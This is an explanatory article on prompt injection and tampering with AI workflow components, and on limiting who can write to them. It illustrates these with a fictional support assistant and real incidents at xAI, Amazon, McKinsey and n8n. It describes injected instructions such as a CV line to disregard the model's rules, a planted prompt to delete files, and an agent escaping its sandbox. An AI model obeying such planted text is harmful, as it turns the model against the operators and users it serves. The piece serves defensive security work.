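# Prompt injection and tampering with AI workflows: restricting who may add or change AI components

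## What an AI workflow is made of, and how text in it can act as a command

An AI workflow is a language model together with the instructions, tools, data and steps that turn it into a working application. A language model by itself only continues text. What makes it useful to a business, such as knowledge of the returns policy or the power to issue a refund, comes from components that people add around it, most of which reach the model as text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that makes the model act against the instructions of the party it serves. Component tampering is more direct, because the attacker adds, replaces or edits part of the workflow itself without authority. Both attacks require write access, meaning the ability to put text, data or code where the workflow will read or run it.

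### One company's support assistant

Brindle Lamps is a fictional company that sells lamps online. Its support assistant answers the customer emails in a queue and refunds small orders without human approval. Staff can also type requests to it in a chat panel. The assistant counts as an agent because its model chooses actions and carries them out through tools.

| Part | What it is | Brindle's version |
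|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user speaks | Two pages by the support manager on tone and returns, including a £40 limit on refunds |
| Model | The trained network that produces text | A large model that Brindle rents over the internet, and a small downloaded one that sorts tickets by topic |
| Tools | Functions the model can call | Look up an order, issue a refund, send an email, track a parcel |
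| Skills | Installable packages of written instructions, often with scripts | A guide to warranty claims from a public registry, a catalogue where people publish components |
| Help articles | Documents that the application searches for useful passages | Staff-written pages on bulbs, wiring and delivery |
| Memory | Notes the assistant keeps between conversations | "Second broken lamp this year" |
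| Tickets | Incoming messages | Emails from anyone who has the address |

The parcel-tracking tool comes from the courier's tool server, a program that provides tools to agents, usually over a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The £40 limit exists only as a sentence in the system prompt, so the refund tool itself will pay out any amount.

This is a normal design. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes much the same parts: a model, external tools, external data, memory and planning steps. The agencies warn that each part gives an attacker another way in.

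### From separate parts to one sequence

Suppose a customer writes that a desk lamp arrived with a cracked shade. Before the model responds, an ordinary program assembles its input. The program starts with the system prompt and adds a description of each tool and its inputs. Anthropic's *Define tools*, documentation for developers who use its Claude models, describes an interface that combines the tool definitions, tool settings and operator's instructions into one system prompt. Skills come next. In Anthropic's design, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt at startup, and reads a skill's full text only when it looks relevant to the task, as the warranty guide does here. The program then searches the help articles, copies in the passages that best match the complaint, adds any saved memory about this customer, and puts the ticket at the end.

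A model receives a single sequence of tokens, each a word or part of one. Markers inside the sequence show where the system prompt ends and a user's message begins. *Chat templates*, a guide from the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, says that even with these markers, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". The markers are conventions that a model learns in training. Two models in the guide, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, are built on the same base model but mark a user's turn differently. If a program leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

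The model then predicts a next token, appends it and repeats. When the output is a tool call, the surrounding program runs the tool and pastes the result into the same sequence, and the model continues from there. So the courier's server has a larger part in the workflow than Brindle may have intended, because any text it returns sits in the same sequence as the support manager's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that a tool can send the model its own instructions this way.

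### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers have met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written web program builds its query by inserting whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname, into the middle of a command. A visitor who types characters that end the surname early and begin a second command can make the database delete a table. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the surname belongs and sends the surname separately, so the database treats it only as a value, whatever the visitor typed.

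Language models have no counterpart to that placeholder. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A database engine handles instructions differently from data, whereas a language model uses all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token.

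His example is a recruiter's application that prompts a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then pastes in each candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in the file telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter meant the whole CV as data, but in the sequence the hidden line is a request in plain English, like the recruiter's own question, and the model may act on it.

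A model may also ignore a command in retrieved text. Training gives current models a strong tendency to follow the system prompt and treat retrieved text as information, and they ignore many crude injection attempts, but this tendency is not a guarantee. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role markers count inside the network. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activity, using identical passages that differed only in their role marker, so that the classifiers could learn only the trace a marker leaves. They then marked real user messages as tool output. In four models, how the messages sounded outweighed their markers, and they still registered as user text at 76 to 88% and as tool output at no more than 20%.

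The misreading also affected how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, 2% succeeded in the group where the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly. The models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and larger models may distinguish the roles more clearly.

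### How the problem got its name

On 3 May 2022 the company Preamble privately warned OpenAI that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, had an injection flaw, which Preamble had found in classification tasks. On 11 September Riley Goodside showed GPT-3 following an instruction inside a sentence it was supposed to translate, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The flaw was already widely known when Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) made the company's report public on 22 September.

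A day later, the software developer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, though a Twitter user had tried out the same phrase in May. Willison hoped for a fix like the one for SQL injection, an interface that takes instructions and data as separate inputs. A reader replied that one GPT-3 model already had separate inputs, and that injection still worked through the data input. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the idea looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture. Researchers are still trying to teach models the boundary between instructions and data or build it into them. *ASIDE* (2025), for example, gives data a different internal encoding from instructions.

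In these first cases the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in material that an application would later fetch for somebody else. They called this indirect prompt injection. When a visitor opened a web page with Microsoft's Bing Chat sidebar switched on, text on the page that the visitor could not see steered the chatbot. Brindle's assistant has an inbox and a memory, so it could face two other attacks that Greshake and colleagues foresaw: hostile emails to automated assistants, and injected text that copies itself into an application's memory and so survives into later sessions.

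### Telling the attacks apart

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the application. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has the necessary permissions, even though the insider is not in the IT group that is allowed to delete logs. At Brindle, the equivalent would be a temp who uses the chat panel to get the assistant to issue a £400 refund.

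Indirect prompt injection comes through content that the model reads. A hostile ticket is the plainest example. Whether an injection is direct or indirect depends more on the channel than on the words. If Brindle opened a chat window on its website, a customer who typed the same sentence there would be injecting directly. Indirect injection is usually worse for anyone securing the application, because the attacker needs no account or other access to it, and the person whose session is affected may see nothing odd.

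An attacker can tamper with a component without needing a model to follow malicious instructions. Martin R's August 2023 NCSC post, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, describes how Python's Pickle format, which is widely used to save models, lets a file run arbitrary code when a program loads it. A tampered copy of Brindle's small ticket-sorting model could therefore take over the server before sorting any tickets.

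Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. The damage is already in the model when Brindle rents it, so no ticket needs to contain hostile text. Martin R cites research showing that this is feasible even for very large models, and with access to only a small part of the training data. If Brindle trained a model on its old tickets, attackers could also use the inbox to poison that model.

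People most often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break the safety rules its maker trained into it. For example, a user might coax a chatbot into writing something it would normally refuse. Willison (2024) distinguishes the two. According to the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application combines trusted text with untrusted text. A user who jailbreaks a model directly isn't performing prompt injection, because there are no instructions from anyone else to subvert.

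However, these terms are not used consistently. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two reference catalogues of attacks, from the security foundation OWASP and the research organisation MITRE, file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A buyer whose supplier promises "prompt injection protection" should ask which of these attacks the product addresses. A filter that stops people from extracting forbidden recipes may not catch a politely worded ticket that asks for a refund.

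### Two cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the warranty guide that Brindle installed contains a paragraph telling the assistant to copy customers' addresses into every tracking request. This is prompt injection, because an outsider's text makes the model act against Brindle's instructions. It is also component tampering, because the paragraph's author had no right to put it there. The employee who installed the skill had authority to add a warranty guide, but nobody at Brindle authorised that paragraph.

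The double label is useful in practice because each half suggests a check that the other would miss. A scanner that looks for malicious code in the skill's scripts will pass over a paragraph of English. A filter on incoming tickets will also miss the paragraph, because it arrives when the skill is installed. In the design Anthropic describes, the skill's name and description go into the system prompt whether or not the assistant ever uses the skill, so a hostile sentence in either would be among the operator's own instructions from the start.

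Suppose the support manager is tidying the system prompt and mistakenly pastes in a line from a test version that tells the assistant to approve refunds without checking the order. Customers start getting money they are not owed. The company loses the same money as it would in an attack, but this is neither injection nor tampering, because there is no attacker and the manager is allowed to edit the prompt.

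Pasting the line would be tampering if the person who did it had no authority over the system prompt, even if they meant no harm. It would be injection if a stranger had written the line for someone at Brindle to copy. Greshake and colleagues describe this kind of attack, in which a website slips an attacker's instruction into a passage that a visitor copies and pastes into ChatGPT without reading.

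### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C offers the "confused deputy" as a better comparison for prompt injection than SQL injection, which may be misleading. A confused deputy is a program with more rights than the person who tricks it into using them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool that the agent uses can then alter contracts and approve payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action they record.

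In conventional software, the fix is to make the program check whether whoever is behind a request is allowed to make it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks this fix won't work for them. The model would have to identify who is behind each request, but its only input is a single sequence of text. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully removed, and that designers should work on making it rarer and less harmful.

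The claim about current models is solid, and the measurements by Ye and colleagues support it. The forecast is less certain, because someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions and data apart, and David C hedges it with "a good chance". A partial fix that stops 99 in 100 hostile tickets is poor protection against someone who can send 100 tickets for free. Even a complete fix can take a long time to spread. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, years after their discovery, and are now rare on websites. That last part is optimistic, since the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA still called the flaw prevalent in March 2024.

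The NCSC has since applied the same reasoning to agents. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports interim advice from August 2026 that organisations should not rely solely on safeguards built into a model, and should give an agent access only to what its task requires. Formal guidance is still to come.

David C tells designers to assume that a successful injection does as much damage as giving the attacker the tools directly. Brindle's refund tool pays any amount, and the £40 limit is only a sentence in a prompt. Brindle therefore has to assume that a stranger who knows the support address could issue a refund of any size, at least until it moves the limit into the tool's code. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after such measures, it may not be a good use for a language model.

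## Listing who can write to each part, and why the number of writers matters

Everyone at Brindle knows that strangers can write to the support inbox, but fewer people know who else can put text in front of the model. The company needs to know who already has write access before it can sensibly restrict that access. It can find out by making an inventory of every part of the workflow and the people and programs that can change it.

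### Drawing up the inventory

The list can start with the full sequence of text that the model receives. For each piece, the reviewer finds where the application stores or fetches it and looks up who can change it there. This check should use the actual permissions on the folder, database or code repository, because job titles can mislead. A former employee, an administrator at the hosting company and a script that runs overnight may all have write access, though nobody would think of them as authors. The list should also include files that run on the server but never appear in the sequence, such as Brindle's small ticket-sorting model.

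The security firm Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) similarly recommends mapping every place where untrusted content can reach the model, then deciding what the worst outcome would be if that content held malicious instructions. An inventory has to cover trusted content as well, because someone who steals the support manager's password can edit the system prompt.

Each entry needs to record who can write to the part (staff, suppliers, customers, strangers or other agents), whether a change lasts, how many users it reaches, and what rights the model has when it reads the part. Rights are the easiest to get wrong, because a component can have more access than its function suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent, much like Brindle's, to which a company adds an outside supplier's scheduling component. The company grants broad access at start-up,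 and the agent keeps relying on that stored decision. An attacker who takes over the component can then use account-management functions that should require a fresh check for every request, and can move on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Brindle's inventory might look like this, with invented headcounts:

| Part | Who can write to it | Does a change last? | Whom does it reach? | Rights at that moment |
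|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Support manager and five colleagues | Until someone edits it | Every customer | All four tools |
| Large rented model | Its maker | Until the next version | Every customer | All four tools |
| Small sorting model | Its publisher; two Brindle developers | Until someone replaces the file | Every ticket | No tools, but code hidden in the file would have the server's rights |
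| Brindle's own tools | Two developers | Until the next release | Every customer | Direct access to orders, payments and email |
| Courier's tool descriptions | The courier | Until the courier changes them | Every customer | All four tools |
| Tracking results | The courier, including depot staff who type delivery notes | One conversation | One customer | All four tools |
| Warranty skill | Its author; staff who can install skills | Until someone updates or removes it | Description: every customer. Full text: warranty claims | All four tools, plus the server's rights if it runs the skill's scripts |
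| Help articles | 25 staff | Until someone edits them | Customers whose question matches | All four tools |
| Memory | The assistant, and so anyone whose text it reads | Until someone deletes the note | One customer | All four tools |
| Tickets | Anyone with the address | One conversation, unless the assistant saves part of it | Usually the sender | All four tools |
| Staff chat panel | Any employee or temp | One conversation | Any customer whose order the request concerns | All four tools |

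The last column of the table hardly changes from row to row. Brindle's assistant has a refund tool with no limit whether it is reading the support manager's instructions or an email from a stranger.

Some rows also feed into others, as when the assistant saves part of a ticket as a memory. The depot worker who types a delivery note has probably never heard of Brindle's assistant. It is worth asking who writes to each writer on the list.

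Even a careful team will miss some writers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but did not check that a person had clicked. Any other extension in the same browser could fake the click and make the assistant read the user's email. Few people would think to list every other browser extension as a writer, but Brindle's chat panel also runs in a browser.

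Inventories go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to keep a registry of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. The same comparison would work for skills, tool servers and people.

### Checking it against the OWASP lists

A team working alone will tend to leave out attacks it has never heard of. OWASP publishes two lists of ten risks that can help it find what it missed. One covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), and its current edition came out in August 2026. The other covers agents and came out in December 2025, although OWASP labels it the edition "for 2026". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) says that its contributors wrote the entries in response to real incidents.

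The table below groups the risks from both lists by the inventory's questions, with each risk's rank in brackets. Several risks could fit in more than one row.

| Inventory question | LLM list, 2026 | Agentic list, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write? | Prompt injection (1), supply chain (4), vector and embedding weaknesses (9) | Agent goal hijack (1), agentic supply chain (4), insecure communication between agents (7) |
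| Does it last? | Data and model poisoning (5) | Memory and context poisoning (6) |
| How far does it reach? | No direct match | Cascading failures (8) |
| With which rights? | Excessive agency (3), improper output handling (10) | Tool misuse (2), identity and privilege abuse (3), unexpected code execution (5) |
| Mostly outside the inventory | Sensitive information disclosure (2), unbounded consumption (6), misinformation (7), hidden context exposure (8) | Exploiting people's trust in agents (9), rogue agents (10) |

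The agentic list is more useful for considering other agents as writers. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copy of a real agent's description, so that the other agents accept it and send it their instructions. Brindle has only one agent, so it can skip that entry for now, but it would have to revisit the entry if the courier replaced its tracking server with an agent.

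The LLM list is stronger on the model and the data behind it. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, the list's supply chain entry covers third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour) as well as ordinary software. The list also has an entry on hidden context, meaning text such as the system prompt that users aren't supposed to see. OWASP advises developers not to rely on hidden context as the only control on what the application may do, but Brindle's £40 refund limit relies on it alone.

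The rankings matter less because they describe the whole industry, not any particular company. But the biggest change near the top of the LLM list supports paying close attention to the rights column. Excessive agency, which means giving an application more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs, rose from sixth place to third, and Citadelo reports that expert opinion and incident records agreed about it.

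Neither list has an entry for the simplest problem an inventory can reveal, which is that too many people can edit the system prompt. A separate OWASP guide, *Development-time threats*, treats system prompts and agent settings as assets that determine how the model behaves, and recommends restricting access to them and recording their versions. It also says that documents an application retrieves need the same protection as training data, since both end up controlling the model.

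### The case for having fewer writers

The argument for restricting write access goes like this:

1. A model may obey any text it reads.
2. Components persist and reach every user.
3. Some components also run code.
4. Detection misses some attacks.
5. So fewer writers means fewer routes in.

Prompt injection came first on OWASP's 2026 list only because of practitioners' votes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP collected 7,714 real incidents from public vulnerability databases and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. These incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and the votes for the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have missed the top ten, which seems at first to count against the claim that a model may obey any text.

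OWASP attributes the low count to teams' efforts to stop injection, which leave fewer successful attacks to reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried injection or if companies didn't disclose the attacks. A vulnerability database is also unlikely to record a single assistant fooled by a single email. The low count is therefore weak evidence about whether models resist planted instructions. Experiments by Ye and colleagues show that some models don't, and the argument requires only that a model may follow such instructions.

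Not all components persist and reach every user. The system prompt does both, but a ticket does not. A help article on wiring persists but reaches only customers with wiring questions. A memory at Brindle affects only one customer, though a planted one can keep doing so for weeks. Restrictions are most useful in the rows where a change both lasts and reaches many users.

An agent's tools determine whether text it reads can lead it to run code. Sotiropoulos describes an attack on Auto-GPT, an early agent that could run commands. The agent visited an attacker's web page and ran a script suggested there, which let the attacker break out of the agent's isolated environment. Brindle's assistant has no tool for running commands, so an email can't do this to it. If a developer added one, nearly every row in the inventory would become a way to run code.

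The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that controls on input, including injection filters, "can partially mitigate" common risks. They add that a compromised outside component can be very difficult to detect because agentic systems are opaque. When an attacker uses an agent's stolen credentials, monitoring software trained on normal activity may not flag the attack for some time. The agencies give no miss rates, so their guidance doesn't show how useful a detector is, but the argument that the number of writers matters only requires that detectors miss some attacks.

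Routes carry different risks and an attacker needs only one, so limiting who can write to one part does not protect the others. If Brindle cut the number of people who can edit the system prompt from six to two, a stranger could still try to get a refund by sending an email. The cut would reduce the risk that someone changes how the assistant treats every customer for months. It makes sense to count writers within each row of the inventory, but a total for the whole table would mean very little because the inbox alone has billions of potential writers.

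### How the risk grows with each account

A list of approved writers doesn't keep out an attacker who has stolen an authorised account's password. This is a reason to keep the list short, since each account on it is another one that an attacker could steal.

Suppose that each writer's account has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that losing one account doesn't change the risk to the others. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. The chance that all *n* accounts stay safe for the year is 0.995^n, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.995^n.

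| Writers | Who that might be at Brindle | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | People who can edit the system prompt | 3% | 0.04% |
| 25 | People who can edit help articles | 12% | 0.7% |
| 120 | Everyone on the payroll | 45% | 12% |
| 600 | Every account, including shops and suppliers that log in | 95% | 80% |

The yearly risk of a compromise rises almost in proportion to the number of writers while the group is small, then levels off as a compromise becomes close to certain. Taking 19 people off a list of 25 lowers the risk by almost nine percentage points. Taking 19 off a list of 600 lowers it by about half a point, so a large company that lets everyone edit everything gains little from removing a few people.

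The right-hand column matters if every change needs a second writer's approval, which means an attacker has to control two accounts. That rule makes a successful attack very unlikely with six writers, but it helps much less with 600, because the attacker can probably find a second stolen account to approve the change.

The formula leaves out a good deal:

- Accounts are not really independent. One convincing phishing email may catch half a department, and a break-in at the company's login system could expose everyone at once. For the same average risk per account, this makes a year with no compromise at all more likely, but it also makes it more likely that several accounts fall together, which weakens the second-approver rule.
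- Accounts are not equally safe. Adding one badly protected account with a 10% yearly risk to Brindle's six would raise the total from 3% to 13%, slightly worse than having 25 ordinary accounts.
- Time adds up. Six accounts over five years carry a risk of about 14%.
- A stolen account is not yet an attack. The thief has to notice that it can edit the prompt, and then get the edit past any checks.
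- Some writers are not people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal the keys agents use to identify themselves when organisations never change them, share them between agents or store them carelessly. Each such key belongs in the count.

Keys can also spread further than anyone planned. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant with a powerful key to a company's code repositories hands a task to a less privileged agent, and the key leaks to that agent along with the task. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then make a private repository public, even though that agent was never officially given write access.

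### Open inboxes and honest mistakes

A support desk can't refuse to read its customers' emails, so Brindle can do almost nothing to reduce the number of people who can write to its tickets. It has to work on the other columns, by keeping ticket text out of the parts that last and reducing what the assistant can do while it handles a ticket. Like David C, OWASP advises planning for injections that succeed, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

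Limiting who can edit a prompt won't prevent every mistake. The support manager who pasted a test line into the live prompt was allowed to edit it, and would be on even the shortest list of writers. Having fewer writers means fewer people can make mistakes, but those who remain may be busier and have fewer colleagues who know the prompt well enough to spot an error.

Checking the change itself helps more here than listing who can make it. *Development-time threats* recommends integrity checks, which compare what is running with an approved version, and notes that they catch mistakes as well as tampering. Such a check would flag a line that the manager pasted straight into the live prompt, but it would miss one that the manager put in the draft if a colleague approved it without reading closely.

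### When staff go round the rules

Strict rules might also lead people to avoid the approved system. If a correction to a help article takes two weeks, an impatient employee may start pasting tickets into a personal chatbot, or set up an agent with skills they chose themselves. Brindle would then have a second AI workflow that isn't in anyone's inventory, which is usually called shadow AI.

Unapproved use of AI at work is common, though estimates vary. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the control of their IT department, as Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports. WICPA's *Survey* (2025) of more than 1,000 employees in the United States found 59%,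 rising to 93% among executives and senior managers. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 44% of employees have used AI in ways that break their employer's rules. Much of the spread is probably due to differences in the questions, since a tool can lack formal approval without being forbidden by a policy.

The reasons people give for using unapproved AI have more to do with missing tools than with strict rules. The Journal of Accountancy reports, apparently from the same American survey, that 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in Britain and the United States, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026), which appears to describe the same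 survey, reports that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if there was no approved option.

Many employees don't know the rules. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved, and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy. Yet 78% of executives wanted to discipline workers for unapproved use.

These findings support the objection less than they seem to. None of them compares strict employers with relaxed ones, so they can't show that strictness causes the behaviour. BlackFog also has security products to sell. And the surveys are about employees taking work to outside tools, where the main danger is a leak. In the Journal of Accountancy's figures, three-quarters of employees using AI without approval had shared possibly sensitive information. The surveys don't measure how often staff add unauthorised components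 to a company's own workflow.

An easy way to answer the objection is to separate suggesting a change from publishing it. Brindle could let all 120 employees propose edits to a help article, let only a handful of them publish, and promise a decision the same day. It could also put a list of approved tools where people will see it. Threatening to punish unapproved use is likely to backfire during the inventory, because people who expect to be disciplined have a good reason not to mention an agent they installed.

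## Deciding who may change prompts, settings and workflow steps

An organisation can let everyone suggest changes and have a handful of people publish them, but this works only if nobody can edit the live application directly. This restriction matters most for the parts the organisation writes itself, such as system prompts, model settings, the code of its own tools and the order of workflow steps.

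### The unapproved edits to Grok

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, noticed a new line in its system prompt instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line once users pointed it out.

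xAI lacked an approval step that the employee couldn't skip. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI left its prompts open for users to read. That openness helped, but users could find the line only after it had gone live.

At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok then started telling users, whatever they had asked, about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim about attacks on white farmers. In examples from The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), one user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance.

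xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, called this an unauthorised modification and admitted that someone had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. So xAI did have an approval step, but the live bot would still run a prompt that had not been through it. The company did not say who made the change, what the text was or how it got past the review.

Much of what people repeat about the incident comes from Grok's own replies, which blamed a "rogue employee" and included what was presented as the added instruction. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* reproduces that text but warns that Grok may have made it up. It also mentions a suggestion that the instruction came through a connected tool instead of the prompt. A chatbot can repeat text from its input, but it has no special information about who put it there.

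A day after the edit, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested this may have been a side effect, since the added instruction reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. xAI never confirmed a link, but the possibility is a good reason to test prompt changes on questions they aren't supposed to affect.

xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the extra checks would have prevented either edit. Publishing and monitoring shorten the time before somebody notices one.

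Publishing system prompts has not reliably shown outsiders which prompts are in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed them partly on a line in the system prompt. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. In May 2026, *grok-prompts by xai-org*, a listing on the code repository tracker SourcePulse, dated the last change to the public copy to six months earlier, although xAI had released new Grok models since then. Outsiders cannot tell whether the prompts in use had changed during that time.

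An xAI employee also reportedly accepted an outsider's edit to the published prompts, though the evidence is thin and comes mainly from programmers discussing it online. One of them said the edit had no effect, which would make sense if the public files were only a copy of the ones Grok used. Some guessed that the employee accepted it as a joke. If the reports are right, no user was affected, but someone with the power to approve changes used it without much care.

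People can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its prompt. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok, which had once named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, no longer did so, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder guesses that the cause was further training or a change in how the system picks its words. Either is possible, and a company that reviews only its prompts would miss both. The choice of model, its settings and any extra training need approval too.

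Approval rules also do little to restrain the people who set them, since a company's leaders can approve a slanted prompt if they want one. Publishing the prompt is a better safeguard in that case, and AI Futures Project argues that governments should consider requiring it. A company could publish one prompt and run another, but the group answers that the law already punishes companies for lying and that whistleblower protection would make such a lie hard to keep up. Brindle could get some of the same benefit by letting all its employees read the live prompt, including those who can't edit it.

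### A build token at Amazon

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant that programmers add to their code editor. In July 2025 an attacker who was not on any list of authorised writers got malicious code into a public release of it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses an automated service to build the assistant from source code in an open GitHub repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), that service's configuration held a GitHub token, which works like a password for programs, and the token had broader rights than it should have had. The attacker used it to add code to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

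AWS does not describe what the code was meant to do, but press reports at the time said it contained a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error in the attacker's code, not an AWS control, stopped it from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It also had to ask customers to update, because copies already installed still contained the code.

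A build service has to read source code but rarely needs to change it. A read-only token could not have been used to add anything to the repository. AWS could also have required a person to review the changes since the last release before approving each new one. Either control might have been enough alone, and the two fail for different reasons, since fatigue can affect a reviewer but not a token's permissions.

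If Brindle lets an overnight script write to the folder that holds the system prompt, anyone who steals the script's key can edit the prompt.

### Prompts in a database that the application could write to

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal AI assistant called Lilli, which answers employees' questions using the firm's own research. On 28 February 2026 the security company CodeWall attacked it with an AI hacking agent that had no login or inside knowledge. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. The Stack reports that the attack cost $20 in model usage.

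McKinsey had made public the technical documentation for Lilli's endpoints, the addresses through which programs communicate with it. Of the more than 200 endpoints, 22 did not require a login. One of these saved users' searches to the database. Its programmers had used parameters for the search terms, the usual defense against SQL injection, but not for the names of the data fields. The program inserted those names directly into the SQL command, which left it open to injection.

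CodeWall says that Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, without releasing new software. The attacker could have told Lilli, which serves a firm of more than 43,000 people, to distort its financial advice or to include confidential details in answers that consultants might paste into client documents.

CodeWall does not report that it or anyone else changed a prompt. Several other points are also less certain than the headlines suggested:

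- The figure of "95 writable system prompts" comes from Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, whom The Stack quotes. CodeWall itself counted 95 "configs", a term that covers model settings as well as prompts, and listed them among things it found beyond the database. How many prompts an attacker could have rewritten is therefore unknown.
- McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the flaw within hours. It said its investigation, with an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. The reply, as The Stack quotes it, neither confirms nor denies that the prompts were writable.
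- CodeWall sells automated attack testing, so it benefits from an alarming story. On the other hand, its founder Paul Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had read and amended the blog post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the passage about prompts.
- CodeWall claims that a changed prompt leaves no log trail. That depends on the database, since many can record every change to a table if someone switches the feature on.

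The flaws that let the agent in were ordinary, as Rai points out, and better programming would have prevented them. But McKinsey's scanners had missed them for two years, so it would be unwise to store prompts on the assumption that the application around them is secure. Lilli has to read its prompts to answer a question, but it doesn't have to change them. If the web application had used a database account that could only read the prompts, the same flaw would have let an attacker see them but not change them.

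### Where editing a workflow means running code

Langflow, n8n, Flowise and Dify are platforms for building AI workflows by joining boxes on a screen. A box might call a model, search a database or run code. The platforms appeal to people who would never edit a program, but the diagrams they draw are still programs. Permission to edit a workflow can therefore amount to permission to run code on the server, using whatever passwords the server holds.

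In December 2025, n8n published an advisory about a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, in the formulas that fill in the fields of a workflow step. Any logged-in user who could edit workflows could write a formula that ran code with the full rights of the n8n server. n8n advised customers who couldn't install the fix immediately to let only fully trusted users edit workflows. In March 2026, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

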